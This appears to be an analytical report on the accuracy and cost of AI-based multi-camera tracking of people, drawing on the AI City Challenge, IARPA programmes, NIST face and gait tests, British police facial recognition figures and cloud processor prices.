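They also found that adding frames helps less than one would expect. Consecutive frames share the same light, angle and obstruction, so averaging them doesn't remove the distortions they share. Their system stores a picture only if it is good and differs from those already stored. It also has to continually merge duplicate identities and delete stale ones, because even a clean gallery gets worse without maintenance.

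A system that has just made an error is more likely to make another. Over a long period, the chain model underestimates the damage after a first wrong link because it stops counting there, while the real system continues to add errors to other people's records. A wrong link also removes a sighting from the person it belongs to, so it makes two routes inaccurate.

Dependence can also make more tracks survive than the simple formula predicts, because some people are much easier to follow than others. Suppose four people in five have a p of 99%, while the fifth wears a common uniform and has a p of 79%. The average p is 95%, so the simple formula predicts that 36% of tracks survive 20 handoffs. The true figure is 66%. Nearly all the surviving tracks belong to the easy group, and fewer than one in a hundred of the uniformed people are followed through all 20 handoffs. The Hamburg study's finding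 that shared clothing colour multiplies false matches suggests that such groups exist. An average p would then understate how many people a city can follow, and would not show which people it keeps confusing with each other.

### What happens when researchers test whole systems

The AI City Challenge, a yearly competition whose organisers include NVIDIA staff, is one of the largest public tests of complete multi-camera tracking. Teams receive synchronised video from every camera in a building and each camera's exact position. They must report where each person or vehicle is at every moment and keep one identity for each throughout. *The 9th AI City Challenge* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which used 42 hours of computer-generated video from 504 cameras in warehouses, hospitals, shops and offices. *Physical AI Smart Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026)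 describes all three recent datasets. For 2026 the organisers added real video from two warehouses, with four and seven cameras, whose workers had given signed consent.

| Year | Cameras in dataset | Video | What teams tracked | Winning HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 953 | synthetic, indoor | people, as positions on a map | 81.2 |
| 2025 | 504 | synthetic, indoor | people, forklifts and robots, as 3D boxes | 69.9 |
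| 2026 | 342 | synthetic, plus two real warehouses | seven classes, as 3D boxes | 56.5 |

HOTA is roughly the square root of detection accuracy times association accuracy, so it isn't a percentage of successful handoffs. If a system found everyone perfectly but split each route into two equal halves with different identities, its association accuracy would be 50% and its HOTA would be 71. With eight equal pieces, its HOTA would be 35.

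The winning scores fell because the task became harder. In 2024 an estimated position within two metres of the true one could count, while the later editions required the estimated 3D box to overlap the true one. The average also includes forklifts and rare robots, and in 2026 the teams had no depth data for the test video. On the 2026 test, the best score rose quickly, from 56.5 when the competition closed in August to 62.4 on 30 October and 65.8 on 6 November. The last jump came mainly from better detection.

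Naeem and colleagues, who held the lead on 30 October, give the clearest account of how tracks break. They ran a public detector on five-minute recordings of warehouses with 4 to 16 cameras. Its tracklets were about 95% pure, meaning that they rarely mixed two people, but it split each person into a median of eight identities. About half of the gaps between pieces lasted longer than eight seconds, and 18% longer than thirty.

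The system then joined the pieces by appearance, rejecting any merge that broke a physical rule. This reduced the median to three pieces per person and the total number of identities from 1,210 to 516, compared with 144 real people. The rule that nobody can be in two places at once blocked 606 merges of people who looked alike, while the limit on walking speed blocked only 52. Joining more pieces raised the measure of how completely the system kept each person's route together from 25% to 44%, but it also joined more strangers, which lowered the measure of how rarely the system mixed people up from 72% to 64%.

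The re-ID network had ranked the right person first in 90% of searches on held-out images, which shows that rank-1 accuracy is a poor predictor of the quality of finished tracks. Much of the accuracy was lost before matching. Even the improved system detected only 45.5% of the people it should have found, under strict rules about position. In one scene, about 90% of the misses at the detector's usual resolution were people less than 80 pixels tall in every camera. City cameras often film people at that size.

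The merging step used future frames, so it is better suited to searching stored video than to following people live. It added 3.7 points to the overall score, partly through similar repairs to the tracks of vehicles and robots. In 2024 the best system that used future frames scored 81.2 and the best live system scored 67.7. For 2025, Wang and colleagues list a live system from NVIDIA at 67.3, close to the winner. That figure may include the competition's 10% bonus for live systems, because the same list gives another live team 31.6, while the official summary gives that team 28.8. Without the bonus, NVIDIA's score would be about 61.

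Live systems lose people because they remember them only briefly. The tracker that came third in 2026 remembers the previous 29 frames, about one second of video (Shrestha, Nakayama and Scott, 2026, *Online Multi-Camera 3D Tracking via ID Prediction over Recurrent Sparse Queries*). Adding that memory, along with limits on how far someone can move, raised its HOTA from 29.6 to 38.0. It still labels anyone out of sight for longer than its memory lasts as a new person when they reappear, and someone crossing a blind gap between two streets is out of sight for a minute or more.

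Much better results are possible where cameras overlap. *ModTrack* (Iyer, Roberts and Ayanian, 2026) reports an IDF1 of 95.5% on WildTrack, which has seven real cameras pointed at the same outdoor area. The system discards any detection that fewer than two cameras support, which removes false detections very effectively. The same rule would discard everyone on a street with one camera per corner. The result is relevant to a shop or a station concourse, where a buyer can install enough cameras to cover each spot twice.

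None of these tests measures p for a city, and Wang and colleagues warn that a strong score doesn't mean a system is ready for use, especially outdoors. The warehouse tests are harder than tracking people on a street because they require more precise positions and the workers dress more alike. They are easier because the camera positions are known, the recordings are short, and few people disappear for long. Still, the fragmentation found over five minutes is a reason to doubt that current systems could follow everybody through a day.

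### Video LINCS and its targets

IARPA's Video LINCS programme aims at conditions much closer to a city's. The software must work with unfamiliar cameras and no list of people to look for, and it must produce complete tracks without human help. In IARPA's announcement, *LINCing People, Vehicles, and Objects in Time and Place* (2024), programme manager Reuven Meth said this capability "doesn't exist today".

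Meth (2024), in *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors (Video LINCS) Proposers' Day*, gave bidders draft targets for each phase, which the formal solicitation could still change. He told them not to expect readable faces or number plates, and planned for at least half of the people to appear less than 150 pixels tall.

| | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
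|---|---|---|---|
| F1, people in the same clothes | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| F1, people seen again after changing clothes | – | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| F1, vehicles seen again soon after | – | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| People to track | 750 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Other people in the video | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Speed compared with manual work | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

F1 here is the same measure as IDF1, and penalises misses and mismatches equally:

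F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct identifications, counted frame by frame, FP the number of wrong ones and FN the number of misses.

In the chain model, the average share of a 20-handoff route covered before the first break is 63% at p = 0.95, 75% at 0.97 and 91% at 0.99. The three F1 targets for people in the same clothes therefore correspond to about these values of p. The match is loose because F1 credits the longest correct piece of a track rather than the first, which makes the targets easier to reach, while every missed detection makes them harder to reach.

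Proposals for the 48-month programme closed in August 2024, so it cannot end before August 2028. The 0.90 target applies to its final year. No programme-wide scores appear to be public. Tu and colleagues, whose work IARPA funded, tested combined face and body matching on two non-public datasets from the programme, one with 26 people and six cameras, the other with eleven cameras. Giving more weight to recognisable frames improved identification on both. But the 26 people in the six-camera dataset are far fewer than the 750 targets and thousand bystanders planned for the first phase.

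### The error rates that each use can tolerate

Retrospective search can work with a p of about 90% and a false match rate as high as one in a hundred. Over 20 handoffs, an officer would expect to repair two breaks. With 200 candidates at each handoff, she would reject about two wrong pictures each time, or 40 in all, which would take minutes. If she lost the person for an hour, the software would return about 450 wrong pictures. Checking them would be tedious, but police would do it in a murder inquiry. Without limits on time and place, the software would return 50,000, so she needs to know roughly where and when to look.

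Following people on a watch list needs a p of about 99% and a false match rate near one in 100,000. Suppose a force follows 100 people who each make 20 handoffs a day. If p is 95%, staff have to recover 100 lost targets a day, and if it is 99%, they have to recover 20. If each handoff involves 200 candidates, the system makes 400,000 comparisons a day. A false match rate of one in 1,000 would then produce 400 false alerts a day, while a rate of one in 100,000 would produce four. A force could manage with worse software if it had frequent anchors and plenty of staff, or if it followed five people instead of 100.

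Tracking a whole population requires more than 99.9% accuracy at each handoff between cameras if anyone is to act on the tracks without checking them. A million people who each make 20 handoffs a day create 20 million matching decisions. At 99% accuracy, 200,000 of these fail every day, and at 99.9%, 20,000 fail. Even then, 13% of tracks would break within a week. The warehouse tests fall far short of this accuracy, with tracks in three pieces per person after five minutes, even though the software could use some later footage.

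A much worse system could still be useful to a state that stores everyone's tracks and looks up one person later. If the matching threshold is strict enough that most errors break a route instead of linking it to the wrong person, a day's route is split into 1 + n(1 − p) pieces on average. With a p of 95% and 20 handoffs, that is two pieces, which an officer could join by hand. So an error rate too high for automatic decisions about a whole population may still be low enough for a searchable record of almost anyone's movements.

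## Field tests of faces, gait and number plates

An anchor repairs a doubtful track only if the camera captures it and the software reads it correctly. Two error rates describe how often this works. The miss rate is the share of searches for people on a list in which the software fails to return them above its threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not on the list in which it returns somebody above that threshold. A stricter threshold lowers the false alarm rate but raises the miss rate, so neither rate means much alone. Police usually publish only false alarms from their operations, because officers check the alerts but nobody counts the wanted people the software missed.

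### Faces in large databases

Software can now almost always match a good photograph of a face to the right person in a database of millions. NIST regularly tests developers' software on photographs the developers have never seen. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports the results for one American developer, Rank One Computing. At a false alarm rate of 1%, its 2018 software missed 31% of the people it should have found among 1.6 million, and its 2023 software missed fewer than 0.3%.

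The newest results extend this to larger databases. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it ranked first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots. It also said it had cut its errors in matching visa photographs to border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, but gave no error rates. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between developers are narrowing, which should help buyers bargain over price.

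Pictures from street cameras are harder to match than mugshots, but accuracy on them is improving faster. Klare, who works for Rank One (now called ROC), found in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (2025) that accuracy on pairs of mugshots had barely changed in three years, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen by more than two thirds. When matching frontal photographs to profiles among 1.6 million people, several programs ranked the correct person first about 95% of the time.

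### Faces of people on the move

NIST has a separate test for moving people. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same recordings. Eleven developers submitted 31 programs for the later test.

| Scene | People on the list | False matches allowed | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
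| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television footage of celebrities | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The concourse most resembles a city street. Fifty actors walked past ten professional cameras, and the best program missed 5% of them. NIST counts a search as a success if the software recognises the person at any moment in the clip, even if it breaks their track into pieces. That is the right test for an anchor, which needs only one good view. But NIST lets the software use up to 1.5 seconds of processor time on each person in each frame, and a live system on a busy camera would need much more hardware to do the same.

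Distance matters more than the size of the list. With long lenses and cooperative subjects, the best programs could recognise people at 300 metres, even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell sharply at 650 metres and beyond. Walk-through recognition at outdoor crossings was still on trial this autumn. Kimery (2026), in *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*, describes a trial of several suppliers' systems on live pedestrian traffic at the US border.

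### Live face recognition in Britain

British police use software to compare the faces of passers-by with a watch list, and officers stop people it flags. London's Metropolitan Police has used this operationally since 2020. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, a rate of 0.0003%.

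The Met then installed fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, so it no longer needed a van. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* reports that the pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and led to 170 arrests. It averaged one arrest every 35 minutes, so the cameras ran for only about 100 hours. The Met also reported 10.5% less crime than in the same months a year earlier, but that comparison can't separate the cameras' effect from everything else that changed.

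| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 arrests |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon | 470,000 | 1 | 170 arrests |
| Sussex Police, three months | 180,000 | 0 | 61 correct alerts |
| British Transport Police, London stations | over 330,000 | 1 | no correct alerts |

The Croydon false alert comes from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the Sussex figures come from its *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Sussex Police called the technology "100 percent" accurate. At the Met's false alert rate, 180,000 faces would produce 0.6 false alerts on average, so zero is the most likely count even if the Sussex system is no better than London's. The station figures come from *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition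 cameras at London stations* (2026), by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Either no wanted person passed the station cameras or the software missed everyone who did, and the published numbers don't show which.

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published an independent study of the facial recognition software that the Met and South Wales Police used. Volunteers on a watch list walked past the police cameras among ordinary crowds. With a list of 10,000 people and a match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers, missed the other 11%, and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000.

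The Met has since used a stricter threshold of 0.64, and its reported false alert rate is about one in 300,000, fifty times lower than in the test. With the same software, the stricter threshold would therefore miss more than 11% of the wanted people who walk past. Better software may have offset some of this, but the operational figures can't show how much.

### Why a tiny false alert rate still produces false alerts

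The expected number of false alerts is the number of faces scanned times the false alert rate:

3,000,000 × 1/300,000 = 10

If the watch list holds 10,000 people, the software made 30 billion comparisons that year and got about one in three billion wrong. Even at that extremely low error rate, a city where a million people each pass 20 face cameras a day would get about 67 false alerts a day, or 24,000 a year. False alerts rise in proportion to the length of the list. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, a list of 1,000 people gave one false alert per 60,000 passers-by, and a list of 10,000 gave one per 6,000.

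The share of alerts that are wrong depends on how many wanted people pass. Suppose the software flags 90% of them and produces ten false alerts for every three million faces. If one passer-by in 3,000 is on the list, three million faces include 1,000 wanted people and produce 900 correct alerts, so about 1% of alerts are wrong. If only one in a million is on the list, there are about three correct alerts, so nearly four in five alerts are wrong. In the station pilot, the extreme case, every alert was false, even though the false alert rate was about 0.0003%, the same as the Met's.

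Results are much worse when operators set the threshold badly. Hom and colleagues cite the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system made thousands of false matches before the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from facial surveillance for five years.

The calculation also shows why laboratory and street figures are hard to compare. Several of the NIST miss rates quoted here allow one false alarm per hundred searches. At that rate, the Met's three million faces would have set off 30,000 false alerts instead of ten. Tu and colleagues found that a stricter threshold lost far more true face matches at long range, which suggests that the miss rate on the street is well above the headline figure for any picture that isn't close and clear.

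### Who gets the false alerts

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, but significance depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was half, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people by chance about one time in twenty. If it was three in ten, this would happen about one time in 600. The Met's claim therefore holds only if Black people made up roughly half the crowd or more, and the published summary doesn't give that share. A later count, in the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, adds little, with 12 false alerts among more than three million faces.

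Laboratory tests have enough data to measure such differences. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which the software produced false alarms about 19 times as often for West African women as for Eastern European women. In another example, the ratio for East Asian women was about 200. Part of the East Asian figure arose because the test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the software more people to confuse them with. This can't explain the West African figure, because the database held fewer West African women than Eastern European women. In a third example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so careful buyers can avoid most of the problem. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026)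 reports that the differences persisted in September's tests of one-to-one matching.

These errors matter for tracking as well as for wrongful stops. A system that uses face matches to identify the people it tracks would most often attach strangers' routes to people in the groups with the highest false alarm rates.

### Faces, gait and body shape at long range

When the face is too small or turned away, software can instead use body shape and gait, the way a person walks. IARPA, the intelligence research agency behind Video LINCS, funded this work through a programme called BRIAR. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes the programme's goal as recognising people from 300 metres or more, through turbulent air, or from steep angles above, using cameras on towers and drones.

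Liu, Chimitt and colleagues built FarSight, one of the programme's main systems, and describe it in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025). It finds each person, sharpens the face if turbulence has blurred it, computes separate embeddings for face, gait and body shape, and combines the scores, giving more weight to those from better images. They tested it by matching footage of 424 volunteers, filmed from up to 1,000 metres away, against two lists of about 880 people each.

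| Evidence used | Right person in top 20, face visible | Miss rate, face visible | Miss rate, face unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 80.0% | 57.1% | 82.5% |
| Gait | 93.2% | 75.9% | 78.3% |
| Body shape | 82.9% | 83.1% | 86.6% |
| All three combined | 95.5% | 44.9% | 69.3% |

The miss rates are measured at a 1% false-alarm rate. Gait is the best single cue for drawing up a shortlist but a poor one for deciding whether the person is in the database, so it suits an investigator searching stored video far better than an automatic alert. Its accuracy barely depends on whether the face is visible. Combining all three cues gives the best result, but it still misses nearly half the people when their faces are visible and more than two-thirds when they aren't. Rank One's 2023 software had a miss rate under 0.3% with a database almost two thousand times larger, so much of the difficulty comes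 from the images rather than the size of the database.

The first version of FarSight missed 79.2% with faces visible, so progress was quick. In a NIST comparison with better enrolment photographs, FarSight missed 32%, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. FarSight processes about seven frames of high-definition video a second on one professional graphics card, so it would need several cards to keep up with one ordinary camera live.

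Tests of gait alone have improved too. *DPAGait* (2026) describes two large collections filmed outside the laboratory. Gait3D has 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras in a supermarket, and GREW has 26,000 people in unconstrained video. The scores up to 2023 come from *Occluded Gait Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026), and the 2026 scores come from *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026).

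| Year | Method | Gait3D rank-1 | GREW rank-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GaitSet | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| 2021 | GaitGL | 29.7% | 47.3% |
| 2022 | MTSGait | 48.7% | 55.3% |
| 2023 | GaitBase | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| 2026 | RRS-Gait | 76.7% | 81.0% |

Laboratory scores can be badly misleading. GaitGL, the 2021 method, recognised 94.5% of people walking normally in an older laboratory dataset, clearly beating GaitSet, but only 29.7% on Gait3D, where it did worse than GaitSet. Clothing changes and obstructions still make newer methods less accurate. Origins, the method in *Learning A Unified Template for Gait Recognition* (2026), reached 64.8% rank-1 when people had changed clothes. The strongest method in the study of obstructed walkers averaged 89.5% with a clear view and 80.5% under the worst obstruction. Like other rank-1 scores, these don't measure how well a system decides whether a person is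 on the list at all, which is where FarSight's gait module did worst.

In the earlier example, a person makes 20 handoffs at 95% accuracy and passes a possible anchor at every fifth camera. The system assigns 63% of sightings correctly without anchors and 91% if every anchor succeeds. If the face camera misses 11% of people, as in the National Physical Laboratory's test, the figure falls to 89%. At FarSight's miss rate of 45% it is 82%, and at 69% it is 75%. An anchor that often fails is therefore much better than none, provided that it rarely identifies the wrong person. The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but someone who wears a hood and a mask will evade every face camera on the route.

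### Number plates

Number plates are the easiest identifier for cameras to read because governments design them to be read. British police standards have required fixed cameras to capture 98% of the plates that a person could see and to read 95% of those correctly. A camera that just meets both standards correctly reads about 93% of visible plates, so if a car passes 20 such cameras, one or two will miss or misread its plate on average.

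Missing one sighting matters little, because the next correct read locates the car again. If misses were independent, a car would get past five cameras in a row about once in 600,000 attempts. In practice misses cluster, because a dirty, bent or covered plate is unreadable at every camera. The standard also counts only plates that a person could see, so it leaves out drivers who deliberately hide theirs.

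Alerts are much less reliable than reads. A randomised trial by the police in Vallejo, California, published in 2018, found that 37% of the alerts from fixed plate readers were misreads. This can happen even with accurate cameras. Suppose 100,000 cars pass and 20 of them are wanted. At 95% accuracy the cameras catch 19 of the 20, but they also misread about 5,000 plates. If one misread in 400 matches an entry on a long list of wanted plates, there are 12 or 13 false alerts, about 40% of the total.

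An investigator who already knows the plate has a much easier task. She can search for plates that differ from it by one character, then discard cars of the wrong make or colour and any that could not have covered the distance in time. If the plate has been cloned, the record mixes the routes of two cars. Even a perfect record shows only the car's route, so to identify the driver she needs a face camera at a petrol station or a car park.

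## What a city-wide system costs to run today

At late-2026 prices, a city with 10,000 cameras would pay about $760 per camera per year to track people live if it already owned the cameras, or $7.6 million a year in total. If it had to install them, it would pay about $1,260 per camera per year, or $12.6 million in total. Computing accounts for about $250 per camera per year in both cases, and most of the rest pays for staff and the cameras themselves.

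Companies publish processor rental prices and speeds, so the computing figures are fairly firm. The cost of poles, network links, licences and staff varies widely between cities, so the estimate assumes round figures for them. It also assumes that each camera records 5,000 passers-by a day, as in the earlier examples, which gives the city 50 million sightings a day.

### Detecting and tracking people

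Finding people in the video and tracking them within each camera's view takes most of the computing. The yearly cost per camera is

C = (P × 8,760 / S) × (f / 30)

where P is the hourly rent of a graphics processor, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, S is the number of video streams at 30 frames per second that one processor can handle, and f is the frame rate that the tracker needs.

NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance* gives values for S. The company ran live high-definition streams through the RT-DETR detector and a tracker, and counted how many streams each of its processors could sustain. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists rental prices for the same processors.

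| Processor | Rent per hour | Streams at 30 frames per second | Cost per camera-year at 30 frames | Cost per camera-year at 10 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.89 | 50 | $510 | $170 |
| L40S | $1.09 | 15 | $640 | $210 |
| RTX Pro 6000 | $2.69 | 29 | $810 | $270 |
| B200 | $8.99 | 47 | $1,670 | $560 |

The B200 was not in the live test, so its row uses NVIDIA's *Performance*, a set of benchmarks for its DeepStream video software. These benchmarks probably overstate how many streams the B200 can handle. They imply 21 streams for the L40S, which handled 15 in the live test, because they use the fastest tracker settings and skip the output. Even so, the B200 is the most expensive choice by a wide margin. Its rent probably reflects demand from companies that run large language models, and a small detector gains little from the extra power.

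NVIDIA advises buyers to stay 10 to 15% below the maximum number of streams. With a 15% margin, an H100 costs about $200 per camera per year at 10 frames per second, and the city needs 79 H100s. A later release of NVIDIA's *RT-CV Performance* gives the same maximum of 50 streams.

Runpod's price for the H100 is close to what renters pay elsewhere. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones, which give $190 and $240 per camera-year. Runpod also rents a version of the H100 for $4.39 an hour, which would give about $300, and NVIDIA doesn't specify which version it tested. A city could pay less by signing a contract, since SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists contract prices of $2.10 to $2.70 an hour for April 2026. It also lists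 on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, so a city renting by the hour might not have found the 79 it needed.

Ten frames per second is a reasonable rate for tracking pedestrians. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres between frames, much less than the usual distance to the next person. At one frame per second they move 1.4 metres between frames, and in a crowd the tracker could easily confuse them with someone else.

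The formula assumes that cost falls in proportion to the frame rate. This is true only if the camera sends fewer frames, because otherwise the processor still has to decode all of them. In another NVIDIA test, described below, an H100's video decoder was 94% busy with 170 streams, although the rest of the chip had spare capacity. At 10 frames per second, the formula puts about 130 cameras on each H100, which is close to the decoder's limit.

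The choice of detector affects the cost more than the rental price does. With a larger version of RT-DETR, the RTX Pro 6000 is the best value in NVIDIA's live test. It handles 17 streams and costs about $460 per camera-year at 10 frames per second. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds whatever the user describes in words, costs at least $1,060.

Tracking distant people also costs more. In the DeepStream benchmarks, RT-DETR shrinks each frame to 640 pixels across, a third of its original width. People under 80 pixels tall, who accounted for most of the misses in one of Naeem and colleagues' warehouse scenes, would then be under 27 pixels tall. Doubling the width and height of the shrunken frame would quadruple the number of pixels and, if computing grows in proportion, raise the cost from $200 to $800. The $200 figure is therefore for tracking people fairly close to the camera.

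### Embeddings and matching

NVIDIA's stream counts leave out re-ID, so computing embeddings is an additional cost. Nir and colleagues report that their network embeds 329 images a second on one A100, an older data-centre processor. If the system embeds five images per sighting, the city's 50 million daily sightings would produce 250 million images a day, or 2,900 a second. Nine A100s could handle this if the work were spread evenly over the day. Renting them from Runpod at $2.09 an hour each would cost $165,000 a year, or $16 per camera.

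Live matching needs enough processors for the busiest hour. If a tenth of the day's passers-by come in that hour, it needs 22 processors and costs about $40 per camera-year. Someone who only searches old footage can process the images overnight and pay the lower figure.

Better-optimised software would reduce the cost further. In NVIDIA's benchmarks, an image network of similar size processed 1,027 images a second on an L40S, which rents for about half as much as an A100. Three L40S cards would handle the average load for about $3 per camera-year, so the $40 in the estimate is conservative.

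Comparing the embeddings costs very little, even though the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cameras. If the system stores one embedding of 2,048 numbers for each sighting, comparing a new sighting with all 50 million from that day takes about 100 billion multiplications, which a modern processor finishes in a fraction of a second. Comparing every sighting with every other takes about 2.6 billion billion. At an assumed 100 trillion multiplications a second, one processor would finish in about seven hours. The limits on time and place discussed earlier remain essential for accuracy, but at this scale a city hardly needs them to save money.

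Allowing for databases and ordinary servers too, embeddings and matching come to about $50 per camera-year.

Following people across overlapping cameras costs more. NVIDIA's software can combine several views into one 3D position, and its calibration tool aligns the cameras with a floor plan. In the benchmarks, an L40S processed 267 frames a second with this tracker and 642 with the ordinary one, although part of the difference comes from a different detector and larger images. A shop or station that covers each spot with two cameras, as the most accurate systems do, would therefore pay for more cameras and more computing per camera.

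### Paying a general model to watch everything

Instead of using this pipeline, a buyer could have a vision-language model watch the video. Stanley (2025), in *Machine Surveillance is Being Super-Charged by Large AI Models*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, put the price at roughly 10 cents per hour of video, or about $876 a year for a camera running continuously.

The comparable price is now higher. These models are priced by the token, a small unit of text or image data. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use 70 tokens per video frame by default, or 252,000 tokens an hour at one frame per second. Google Cloud charges $0.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of its cheaper models, under an offer that ends on 31 December 2026. That is 19 cents an hour, or about $1,660 per camera per year, excluding the charge for anything the model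 writes. Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger model, has a list price of $4 per million tokens on Google Cloud, or about $8,830 per camera per year. For 10,000 cameras, the two models would cost $17 million and $88 million a year.

Running a smaller model on rented processors is cheaper. NVIDIA's *RTVI-VLM Performance* tests an open model, Cosmos3 Nano Reasoner, on video sampled at eight frames per second. One H100 can handle 51 streams if the model answers a fixed yes-or-no question every ten seconds, or 33 if it describes each clip. With 15% spare capacity, that costs about $580 or $900 per camera-year, respectively. Stanley's figure is therefore still a fair estimate for a buyer that runs the model itself.

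None of these prices includes tracking people. A description such as "a woman in a green coat walks towards the underpass" helps an officer find a clip, but it fits many women. In Zhang and colleagues' matching test, a large Gemini model also did worse than a small specialised one. A general model would therefore run in addition to the tracking pipeline, and would more than triple the cost of computing.

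NVIDIA's *RT-Embed Performance* describes a cheaper form of ordinary-language search, in which a network turns every ten seconds of video into one embedding and the user searches the embeddings by typing a description. In the test, one H100 handled 170 streams, limited by its video decoder, so this costs about $175 per camera-year with 15% spare capacity.

Buyers with a specific question don't need to run a model all day. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens* reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash chose which parts of each video to watch in a long-video test and answered questions with about 90% accuracy for close to $0.10 each. If each question covers one hour from one camera, an officer could check three hours of footage from 20 cameras for about $6.

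### Storing video and storing people

A high-definition camera that sends 4 megabits a second produces 43 gigabytes of video a day, or 1.3 terabytes in 30 days. Runpod charges $0.05 per gigabyte a month for storage, so keeping the last 30 days of video there would cost $780 a year per camera, more than the whole $760 estimate for an existing camera. But Runpod's storage is meant for data that processors are working on, and a city would normally buy its own disks. If a usable terabyte costs $100, including servers and spare copies, and lasts five years, storing the same 30 days of video costs about $26 a year per camera.

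The embeddings take up roughly a four-thousandth as much space as the video. At one byte per number, 5,000 embeddings of 2,048 numbers come to about 10 megabytes a day, or 3.7 gigabytes a year. Even at Runpod's price, keeping the past year of one camera's embeddings would cost about $2 a year.

Many camera operators delete video after a few weeks, partly because it takes up so much space. That practical limit on surveillance doesn't apply to a record of who passed which camera, which costs almost nothing to keep for years. Officers would also want a picture of each person to check the matches. If each picture takes 20 kilobytes, a year of them comes to 37 gigabytes per camera, which is less than a day of video. A law that limits how long police may keep video does little to limit this record unless it also covers embeddings and cropped pictures.

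The same difference affects the network. In Lin and colleagues' system, a computer beside the camera sends embeddings and pictures instead of video, which cuts the average load from 4 megabits a second to about 10 kilobits. At a dollar per gigabyte, sending one camera's video over a mobile connection would cost $1,300 a month, and sending the embeddings and pictures would cost about $3. The lower cost would let a police force put cameras wherever there is electricity and a phone signal.

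NVIDIA found that one of its small computers, the Jetson Orin NX with 8 gigabytes of memory, processed a single 30-frame-per-second video stream at only 21 to 24 frames a second. To keep up, it needs the camera to send 15 frames a second or the detector to skip every other frame. With either change, one board per camera is enough for detection and tracking, although computing embeddings would add to its load.

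### Cameras, licences and staff

In 2025 Strategy&, a consulting business owned by PwC, roughly estimated that about 200 AI-equipped cameras in a small area would cost $650,000 to $1 million over the system's lifetime, or $3,000 to $5,000 each. Strategy& doesn't break down the total or say how long the system lasts. If it lasts eight years, the middle of the range is $500 per camera per year.

The table below splits that $500 into plausible parts. It assumes that a camera costs $2,000 including its pole, cabling and installation, that repairs and electricity cost $100 a year, and that a network link costs $10 a month. The parts may be slightly too high, because Strategy&'s total also covers some analysis. But 200 cameras close together can share poles and cables, so a city that spreads its cameras over many streets would pay more for each.

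Licences are the least certain item, and the $100 in the table is a guess. A buyer can avoid them by building on free models, but then has to pay engineers. NVIDIA claims that AI coding agents can cut the time to build a video pipeline with its software from eight weeks to eight hours, but a city would still have to connect, test and maintain the pipeline.

Staff cost more than any other item. Filling one control-room post day and night takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them. If a city follows 100 people on a watch list and assigns ten to each operator, it needs ten posts, or about 52 employees. At $60,000 each, they cost $3.1 million a year. Ten engineers at $100,000 each add $1 million, which brings the total to $4.1 million a year, or $410 per camera. This doesn't include the officers who stop people.

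| Item | Existing cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, pole and installation | – | $250 |
| Repairs and electricity | – | $100 |
| Network link | – | $120 |
| 30 days of video | – | $30 |
| Detection and tracking | $200 | $200 |
| Embeddings and matching | $50 | $50 |
| Licences | $100 | $100 |
| Staff | $410 | $410 |
| **Total per camera-year** | **$760** | **$1,260** |

Staff account for more than half the cost of running existing cameras and a third of the cost for new ones. For new cameras, another 40% goes to the camera itself, its network link and its upkeep. Computing is a third of the cost for existing cameras and a fifth for new ones, so if it were free, a city would still pay $510 per existing camera or $1,010 per new one. A city with no cameras would also need about $20 million upfront to buy and install them.

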